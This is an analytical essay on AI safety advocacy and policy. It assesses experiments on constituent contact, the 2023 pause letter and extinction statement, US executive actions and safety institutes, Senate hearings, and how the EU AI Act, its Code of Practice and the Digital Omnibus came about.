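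The second experiment, by Bergan and Richard Cole, took place in Michigan in 2011, when a coalition was campaigning for a bill requiring public schools to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The 148 legislators were randomly assigned to receive no calls or about 22, 33 or 65. Those who received any were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, according to *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015). Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22. The legislator's party and the closeness of the last election made no detectable difference either.

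These are large effects from small samples. If Bergan split the 120 New Hampshire legislators evenly, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points between the halves before adjusting for party and past votes, which can narrow that margin. The true effect may well be smaller than 20 points. Even a real shift of 12 points changes the result only when the vote is close. Bergan also warns that bullying was a little-publicised issue on which the parties had no settled positions, and expects calls to matter less on more prominent and polarised issues.

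*Writing Your Representatives* applies the two experiments to AI bills anyway. It estimates that 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress, and that changing an outcome outright would cost about $58 million, much of it the value of volunteers' time. For California the estimate is $3.1 million. The calculation assigns an effect to each message and scales it by population, but in Michigan extra messages added nothing. Dividing the 12 points by 22 calls gives 0.55 points per call, while dividing by 65 gives 0.18, so using the 65-call group triples the estimated cost per vote. If legislators respond to being contacted at all, rather than to the number of messages, members of Congress may barely notice another campaign, since they were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. The essay presents its conclusion as tentative, and the figures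 for Congress are guesses.

Two other experiments support the idea that legislators respond to what their voters want. A 2020 study by Yan, which Camp and colleagues describe, found that a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but it found some evidence that calls from constituents did. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about their governor's spending proposals, according to an abstract quoted by Washington Monthly. Serlin and You report that legislators who saw the results for their own district were more likely to vote in line with them. Showing a legislator a local poll therefore helps a bill only if the district's voters like it, and can hurt the bill if they don't.

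Legislators also judge messages by whether they agree with them. Bergan and two colleagues asked elected local officials to assess an invented email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email rated its writer as less informed, less sincere and less representative of the community. When the email cited a study, officials were more willing to accept that the writer understood the issue, but nobody has shown that citing a study makes them more likely to change their vote.

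There is less evidence from parliamentary systems. In 2019 Britain's main anti-Brexit organisation randomly assigned 119,362 supporters to receive one of four emails urging them to write to their MP, or no email. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues tested whether the supporters would write, not what the MPs did next. A more relevant 2025 experiment by Rasmussen and Otjes, summarised by Serlin and You, found that public opinion strongly affected how Danish and Dutch politicians said they would vote, while interest groups only reinforced the views of politicians who already agreed with them. Party discipline might still override those intentions in a real vote.

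### Emails about AI

One large experiment concerns AI itself. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, nearly every state legislator in the country (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six versions at random. The email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background about the think tank, and it presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

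Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the background email, and stories raised it by 34%. If, hypothetically, 10 offices in 100 had engaged with the background email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the others, and the gap between stories and expert information would be less than one office. The ethical version did as well as the economic one in both parties. Offices engaged more in better-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

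This is useful to someone trying to fill a webinar, but it is very weak evidence about whether emails change laws. An assistant may have clicked the link, and a legislator may attend a webinar to argue against it. Researchers at Penn State ran five similar trials with emails about drug policy, each with thousands of messages, and they too measured opens, clicks and replies. The AI emails also didn't test the argument safety advocates most want to make, that humans could lose control of AI. A story about a wrongful arrest involves a named man and an event that has already happened, so a story about that risk may work differently.

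The politics of AI has also changed. Early American AI policymaking appeared bipartisan, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025). An email is less likely to make a difference if a legislator already knows the party's line on AI.

### Which acts each tactic has moved

| Tactic | What researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stories or expert information about AI, by email | Clicks and webinar attendance | 28% to 34% more than a basic email |
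| Describing visitors as donors | Meeting with a senior official | 18.8% against 5.5% |
| Describing visitors as donors | Cosponsoring the bill | Too few cases to tell |
| Briefing in person by an outside advocate | Cosponsoring a bill | No clear effect |
| Briefing in person by caucus staff | Cosponsoring a bill | About 5 points in one experiment, unclear in another |
| Research sent by a lobbyist | Tweeting support | No clear effect |
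| Emails or calls from constituents | Voting for a bill | 12 to 20 points |

The largest effects are on votes, which is odd because votes ought to be harder to change than tweets. This is probably partly because of who sent the message. Legislators could guess what a college wants without reading its lobbyist's research sheet, but they often lack the information they get from a voter's call, and they value it. A legislator who is present for a vote also usually has to choose a side, so a slight preference can decide which one. Tweeting or cosponsoring takes some initiative, and the easiest response to a request for either is to do nothing. Luck may also explain the results of the two experiments on constituents, since each covered a single campaign.

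The result for votes may be compatible with the legislative logic, under which movements lose influence as a bill gets closer to passing, though the two seem to conflict. Suffrage and the Equal Rights Amendment were famous causes, and legislators had already heard from many people about them. Few people were phoning Michigan legislators about bullying policies. An AI bill in a state legislature could resemble the Michigan case if the parties haven't yet taken sides. A fight in Congress over preemption, with money and party leaders on both sides, looks much more like the Equal Rights Amendment, and a few dozen phone calls are unlikely to decide it.

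## How did AI safety reach government agendas in 2023, and why did little of it become law?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Safety advocates then published two well-known appeals. By early November 2023, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, the EU and 28 countries, including China, had signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and Britain and the United States had each announced a public institute to test frontier models. The dates alone don't show whether officials were responding to the appeals or to ChatGPT.

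British ministers credited ChatGPT with putting AI safety on the agenda. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Some critics think that talk of extinction created the hype about AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, and worry about extinction followed. Advocates could still have influenced what officials did once they were worried, so it helps to look at what officials wrote and said after each appeal.

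### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March, eight days after GPT-4. The letter called for a six-month pause on training any model more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. It also listed more ordinary measures, such as dedicated regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, watermarks and liability for harm. More than 30,000 people signed, but no lab paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

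The clearest official response came within a month, from twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU AI Act, including both lead negotiators. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements", and they did not endorse a pause. They promised to add rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, and asked Biden and the president of the European Commission to convene a global summit. Because the members mention the letter by name, their response is good evidence that it helped put AI safety on the agenda. However, they also wrote that the public's sudden access to powerful AI had already made them rethink their work.

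The letter's connection to the White House is much weaker. On 4 May Vice-President Harris and much of Biden's senior staff met the heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (White House, 2023). MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* reports that Biden dropped in and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what protection society needed. By June top officials were meeting two or three times a week about AI. The campaigners Biden met that month included Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Jim Steyer of the children's media group Common Sense Media, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League (Fortune, 2023). They were better known for their work on social media, children and biased algorithms than for warnings about losing control of AI.

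On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, reposted it with the comment "The government is looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He quoted the statement five months later, when he announced the AI Safety Institute. It probably mattered to him who had signed, because Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers were warning of the risks themselves.

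But the statement can't have started British policy. Sunak had already discussed "existential threats" with the same three chief executives on 24 May, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), and his government had announced in April the taskforce that later became the institute. The statement may have made the existing policy easier to defend, because it showed that respected people shared the prime minister's concern about human extinction.

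In April European negotiators asked Biden and the Commission to hold a summit on AI, and in June Sunak announced that Britain would host one on AI safety. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he wanted the participating countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The declaration they signed at Bletchley Park on 1 November refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and to problems in controlling AI systems. Advocates had spent years trying to get governments to use such language, but the declaration did not oblige anyone to act. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, had said in September that the British process was now the best hope of slowing AI down, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), but no slowdown followed.

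The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the institute's letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and lists a stronger draft of the EU law, congressional hearings and White House meetings among later developments. Only the European item comes with a document in which officials cite the letter and promise rules. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained on the same page, "No new laws have passed."

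### What each measure could make a company do

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to check that their products were safe before releasing them, and some commitments involved outside scrutiny, but the government attached no penalty for breaking any of the commitments.

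Biden's order of 30 October had more force because it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make leading developers share safety test results and other information with the government. It did not give any official the power to stop a developer from releasing a model. Most of the rest of the order assigned work to federal agencies, such as writing standards for testing and guidance on labelling AI-made content (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*).

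The institutes had no power over companies. The UK government wrote that its institute was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for decisions about releasing models and would set up voluntary channels for sharing information. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the American institute and the one Japan founded in February 2024 had no regulatory powers either. The institutes offered technical expertise, with budgets of about £100 million until 2030 in Britain and $10 million for 2024–2025 in the United States.

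| Measure | What a company had to do | If it refused | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, July 2023 | Keep its own promises | Bad publicity | The company |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report safety tests and other information on its most powerful models | The government could enforce reporting, but not block a release | The next president |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing | Not applicable | Any country that signed |
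| British and American institutes, November 2023 | Nothing (testing was voluntary) | No penalty | Ministers in Britain, the Commerce Department in the US |

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes approving quotations from all seven companies that had made the July commitments. They would probably have been less supportive of an institute that could block their products.

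### A quick order and a quick repeal

Biden could sign the order without a vote in Congress, and did so less than six months after the May meeting. "We can't move at a normal government pace," he told his chief of staff. Boak and O'Brien report that Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media, and that he had seen fake images of himself and his dog. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing him about harms that AI was already causing. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, but an aide who watched it with him suggested that he was already worried. Such anecdotes can be exaggerated, as the title of Drezner's *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* warns. Boak and O'Brien mention neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement.

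If Politico's reporting was right, a few people who helped draft Biden's executive order may have done more than 30,000 signatories to bring about its reporting requirements, the one rule from 2023 that bound American developers. Politico reported that December that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a critical role in writing the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises the story and notes that RAND received significant funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for much of the work on AI safety. RAND's spokesman replied that its job is to do research and share it. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* makes a similar accusation. In it Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, responds that he followed every ethics rule and answered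 only to the president and senior White House staff.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order just as easily on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The longest deadlines Biden had given the agencies expired only about a week before Trump won the election.

The American institute outlasted the order, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. The center was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to help resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. Congress had never established the institute by statute, so the department could change its name and mission by announcement.

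Britain's institute also had no statute behind it, which made it easy to undo. But Labour chose to keep it after taking office in July 2024, and in February 2025 replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* (Computing) described this as a turn towards crime and away from ethics. But in the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government still said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

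### The Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026) analysed all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorting the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouping passages of testimony by theme. Three ideas recurred in industry representatives' testimony and senators' remarks: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building AI that carries American values, which strict rules would endanger.

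At the first Senate hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned both among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Two of the three witnesses that day, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal brought up the experts' call for a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush.

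Leach concludes that industry influenced how senators understood AI and which kinds of regulation they thought possible. That is plausible, but the quotations don't show who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker described AI as a genie out of its bottle at the first hearing, and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia used the same image at the third. Senator Chris Coons also worried about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, eleven months before a company founder quoted by Leach warned against the Chinese model of regulation. Senators may have taken these ideas from earlier lobbying or from newspapers, or held them all along.

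The witness list was also more mixed than Leach suggests. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but the paper's own list has 21 people, of whom eight are labeled simply as tech industry and another five as having a partial or former connection to it. Those five include Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Altman while on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, who had resigned from the company over safety. None of the six advocacy groups that recur in this history had a witness, although three signatories of the pause letter (Bengio, Russell and Marcus) testified at the first two hearings.

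At the first of these hearings, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law centred on a licensing system. So a leading company and senators from both parties had publicly supported rules stricter than any in force, but Congress did not pass them. The legislative logic from the research on suffrage would predict this.

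### Why no statute followed

The change of government explains what happened to Biden's order, but not why Congress passed no law on frontier AI in the nearly fifteen months the order was in force. Biden was president throughout and Democrats held the Senate, though Republicans held the House and any bill would have needed some Republican votes in both chambers. In Britain, the government that organised the Bletchley summit had already chosen not to legislate. Sunak said a week before the summit that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

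Industry opposition is hard to assess because it works best when no vote takes place. In 2023 the big companies mostly welcomed governments' proposals, which were mostly voluntary. The companies may have headed off something tougher by cooperating, or ministers may never have wanted anything tougher. The second explanation seems more likely in Britain, where the government had published its light-touch plan in March. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the same "pro-innovation" approach the day after the extinction statement. Sunak called it a point of principle. Companies could have lobbied for this approach before March, but they did not have to talk him out of a planned law.

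Another of Sunak's reasons was that a government can't write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He put losing control of AI among the most unlikely risks and said some experts thought it would never happen. Some philosophers think the case for worrying about this is still too weak. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument. It disputes recent versions of one of the two main arguments, which is that capable AI systems would seek power.

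Voters were less doubtful. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement. (Agreeing that something should be a priority is easy when nobody asks what should come lower on the list.)

Congress has a mixed record even on AI harms that nobody disputed, which suggests that weak evidence wasn't the only obstacle to legislation. The subcommittee held one hearing on election deepfakes a few months after voters in New Hampshire got calls that used a fake Biden voice, but no federal law on such deepfakes followed. In May 2025, however, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The victims were identifiable and almost nobody defended the practice. Clear harm seems to improve a bill's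 chances but not guarantee that it passes.

Advocates had tried to make their subject more concrete by talking about engineered pathogens. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, argues that this damaged their credibility. Policy groups usually hedged their claims, but after a short meeting officials remembered the frightening scenario and not the caveats, and some thought the danger was more urgent than it was. When evidence later suggested that existing models posed limited biological risks, the advocates who had emphasized these risks looked unreliable.

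Leicht names no official who lost faith in this way, so the claim rests on the impressions of someone who works in the field. Later evidence also gives the warnings more support. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions over biology with its ChatGPT agent. Neither company had shown that a novice could succeed with its model's help. Still, an official who rightly dismissed the warnings about the models of 2024 could have been wrong about models released a few months later.

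Leicht also points out that safety rules impose new paperwork and duties on companies immediately, while preventing a future catastrophe makes nobody's life noticeably better in the near term. This fits what happened in 2023, when governments mostly chose measures that cost companies very little. Industry opposition would produce the same pattern, though, since companies fight hardest against the rules that cost them most. The two explanations differ over what would happen if companies dropped their objections. On Leicht's account, safety bills would still be a low priority because legislators could not show voters anyone who had benefited. Altman's support for licensing led to no law, which is weak evidence for Leicht's account, since OpenAI was only one company and its later lobbying may have been less supportive.

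Leicht concludes that advocates should have spent more of their effort in this first window on institutes, which attracted little opposition, and left binding rules for later. The fate of the American institute counts somewhat against this, though Leicht had warned that its link to a contentious order made it vulnerable. Waiting for a better window makes sense if dangers grow gradually and give visible warnings. Leicht accepts that the case is weaker if capabilities jump suddenly, and that advocates who thought 2023 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

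Advocates' reliance on one party probably did some damage. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) linked the administration's AI policy to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, and reported that he had spent more than $50 million on electing Biden. The Republican platform that summer promised to repeal the order. But advocates who wanted an executive order in 2023 had to work with a Democrat, because only the sitting president could issue one. Trump revoked the AI order in the same document as 77 other Biden orders and memoranda, on subjects from immigration to climate, and he would probably have revoked it whoever had paid for the research behind it.

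## How did the European Union pass binding rules, and what did advocates add?

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Among other things, it requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Getting the Commission to propose a law is usually the hard part of passing one. It had already done so when general-purpose models became famous, so advocates only needed to secure an amendment to a bill that most governments already wanted.

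Starting afresh would have taken much longer. The Commission opened its main public consultation on AI rules in February 2020, and the law came into force about 54 months later. At the same pace, a process begun when ChatGPT appeared would have produced a law around May 2027. This is a rough guess, since the Commission can move faster when it wants to. The political mood would also have been less friendly to a new bill, because by late 2025 the Commission was proposing to postpone parts of the Act.

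### A law about uses

The first draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. Demand for such a law existed without a safety lobby. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 responses that organisations based in the EU sent to the 2020 consultation. Respondents rated six worries about AI and six possible mandatory requirements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

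| Respondents | Average concern about AI | Average support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. But even they averaged above 4 for mandatory requirements. These are only stated preferences, from organisations that knew officials would read them, and Tallberg and colleagues did not test which organisations got what they wanted. The questions also show how far the Commission was from the safety movement's concerns in 2020. They covered discrimination, fundamental rights, unexplained decisions, inaccuracy, compensation and a general worry about safety, but none specifically addressed losing control of AI or weapons.

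A general-purpose model has no specific use until someone builds a product on it. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* explains that the first draft automatically excluded systems designed without a specific use from the high-risk category, which would have exempted their developers from several requirements. If a firm had used a chatbot to rank job applicants, the firm would have had duties, but the chatbot's developer would have had few, despite knowing far more about the model.

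### How general-purpose models got into the text

Officials had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, circulated new articles on general-purpose AI. In May, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) recommended wording for Articles 4a, 4b and 4c, which are not in the Commission's draft. So the institute seems to have been editing a text that officials had already started.

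That month the institute's Risto Uuk and a co-author, Kris Shrishak, also complained in the press that a report from Parliament's two leading committees did not make developers clearly responsible (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI* (2022)). In October the institute published a letter in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties that would apply to developers in advance. They pointed out that only a few companies made such systems, all with plenty of money and expertise (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022)).

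American companies lobbied against rules for general-purpose AI. Microsoft told the Czech government, which chaired the Council next, that it saw "no need for the AI Act to have a specific section" on such systems, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, uses internal documents to describe years of pressure from US technology companies, with late support from the US government. It concludes that the lobbying worked, because the Council and Parliament had both put off the question. The Council's December 2022 text extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to settle the difficult parts later, according to the group's *Byte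 by byte* (2023).

The Council adopted that text on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release but after months of negotiation, so ChatGPT can't explain why general-purpose AI first entered the bill. This makes it more plausible that advocates had an effect, though officials may have decided to include it on their own. The text contained mostly a promise of later rules, and substantive duties were added only after ChatGPT's release.

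Parliament wrote those duties. The twelve members who replied to the pause letter in April 2023 had promised rules for foundation models, and in June the full Parliament voted to make developers assess and reduce foreseeable risks and register their models in an EU database. Safety groups had asked for this, and so had the Mozilla Foundation and researchers from the AI Now Institute and other organisations, in a brief that 57 more people and institutions signed. Few of them came from the safety movement, and several of the researchers are better known for work on discrimination and corporate power.

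While Sam Altman toured capitals calling for global regulation, OpenAI was asking EU officials to lighten its own regulatory burden, and some of its amendments also appeared in the 2023 text, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*, which summarises documents that TIME magazine obtained. Researchers who use process tracing look for this kind of match between requests and legal text, but officials may already have been planning the same changes.

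### Three governments try to take the rules out

According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), Parliament and the Council held their first four negotiating sessions between June and October 2023. Companies had much better access to the people involved than anyone else did. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 66% of the meetings members of Parliament held on the Act in 2023, and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials, were with corporate interests. Businesses had supplied about 40% of the responses that Tallberg and colleagues studied, so their share was higher in meetings, where access was scarcer, although the two counts cover different years and topics. Meta also sent governments 134 pages of proposed changes.

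The Future of Life Institute prepared for an argument about competitiveness. In July, its *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) argued that computing power, data, talent and investment in them, rather than regulation, would decide the fate of European AI. But the institute's opponents now included European companies, which governments were more eager to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, wanted lighter rules for its models, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that President Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, and that the German non-profit LAION, which publishes open datasets, pressed for similar treatment.

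In October officials from France, Germany and Italy met industry representatives. In November the three governments proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says their opposition severely derailed the negotiations. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population. These three had about 47%, so they needed only one more country of any size.

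It isn't clear that Big Tech was responsible for this, although the title of the *Social Europe* piece suggests it was. American companies had opposed these rules for years without getting a large member state to threaten the whole bill over them. Mistral, a French company that promised to compete with the Americans, could make the same request while appearing to defend the national interest. The distinction between Mistral and Big Tech became less clear in February 2024, when Microsoft announced an investment in the company.

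Parliament refused to drop the rules, and its officials walked out of a meeting in November over the issue. Both sides also had a reason to settle. European elections were due in June 2024, and a failure to agree would have put the entire Act at risk, including the parts that France, Germany and Italy wanted. This is a further advantage of amending a bill in progress. In Washington an opponent of AI rules can usually win by letting a bill die, but here killing the amendment could have meant killing three years of work on everything else. (The deadline helped the three governments as well, since Parliament did not want to lose the Act either.)

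The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A second set of duties covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate others. Developers of such models must:

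- evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the models against theft and attack

Very few models had reached the threshold in 2023, so most European start-ups were below it. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless their model poses a systemic risk. This looks like a compromise between Parliament and the French government. Safety groups got binding duties for the models that worried them most, while most of what Mistral was then making faced lighter ones. The Act does not require companies to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and it does not pause AI development.

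### How much of this was the advocates' doing?

Safety advocates probably did not cause the EU to regulate general-purpose models. Officials had drafted articles on these models by mid-2022, digital rights groups also wanted them, and the members of Parliament who later strengthened them were responding to ChatGPT as well as to the pause letter. Research on EU lobbying also suggests that this result was not unusual. In *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Dür and colleagues studied many policy issues and found that outcomes tend to move towards what citizen groups want and away from what business wants, especially when conflict is high and Parliament has more power. Both conditions applied to the AI Act. However, two earlier studies, by Klüver and by Mahoney, had found that the type of group makes no difference. "Success" in this research also means only that the law ended up near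 a group's position, which can happen without the group's help.

Advocates' claim to have saved the rules in November 2023 is somewhat better supported. Parliament's lead negotiators had answered the pause letter with a public promise, and politicians find it awkward to abandon such a promise seven months later. But Parliament as a whole had voted for the rules by then, and it rarely gives up a voted position easily. An email or draft showing that a wavering negotiator held firm because of a safety group would be much stronger evidence. Published accounts of that month are mostly about companies and governments.

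The advocates' influence is easiest to see in which harms the rules cover. In 2020 the Commission asked about discrimination and compensation. By 2026 the large-scale harms that developers of systemic-risk models must address included chemical, biological and nuclear incidents and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The safety movement had taken up these subjects long before the Commission did. They may have reached the rules indirectly, through the Bletchley Declaration, which covers similar risks and which the EU had signed five weeks before the December deal. Without the safety groups, the EU would probably still have rules for general-purpose models, but with more about copyright and discrimination and less about catastrophe.

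*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but questions how enforceable, democratic and future-proof it is. The Act's duties are very general. "Assess and mitigate" could mean a few pages of reassurance or months of outside testing, and the Act left that choice to a later document.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signing and following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that refuse must show this by other means. The drafting gave safety groups a second chance to influence the law, when few voters were paying attention.

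Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but the Commission also held separate workshops for model developers. A study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta complained in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation. The group says that such lobbying weakened the Code, but its study came out before the final text. A regulator also has some reason to talk more to the companies that must carry out its rules.

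Some safety researchers helped draft the code of practice, a kind of access that the count of workshops doesn't capture. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* describes separate working groups on risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance for models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, chaired the one on mitigation. Baumgartner and colleagues found many advocates inside the American government, and something similar happened here. It would be odd to credit the text to lobbying, since the people who wrote it already held advocates' views.

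The final Code requires signatories to examine four risks in every systemic-risk model: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, but industry won exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The third draft removed large-scale discrimination from the list of compulsory risks, although signatories must still consider threats to fundamental rights. The safety groups therefore gained more from the Code than the rights groups that had campaigned with them in 2022.

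By 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, and Meta had refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral's signature is a little surprising given its stance in 2023. The duties may have been lighter than it had feared, or signing may have become the easiest way to comply with a law it couldn't avoid. Meta's refusal suggests that, even after the lobbying, the Code required something a large company did not want to give.

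### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission began to loosen the Act before most of it applied. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness was very influential in Brussels, also called for a pause on the high-risk rules. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

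Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
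|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

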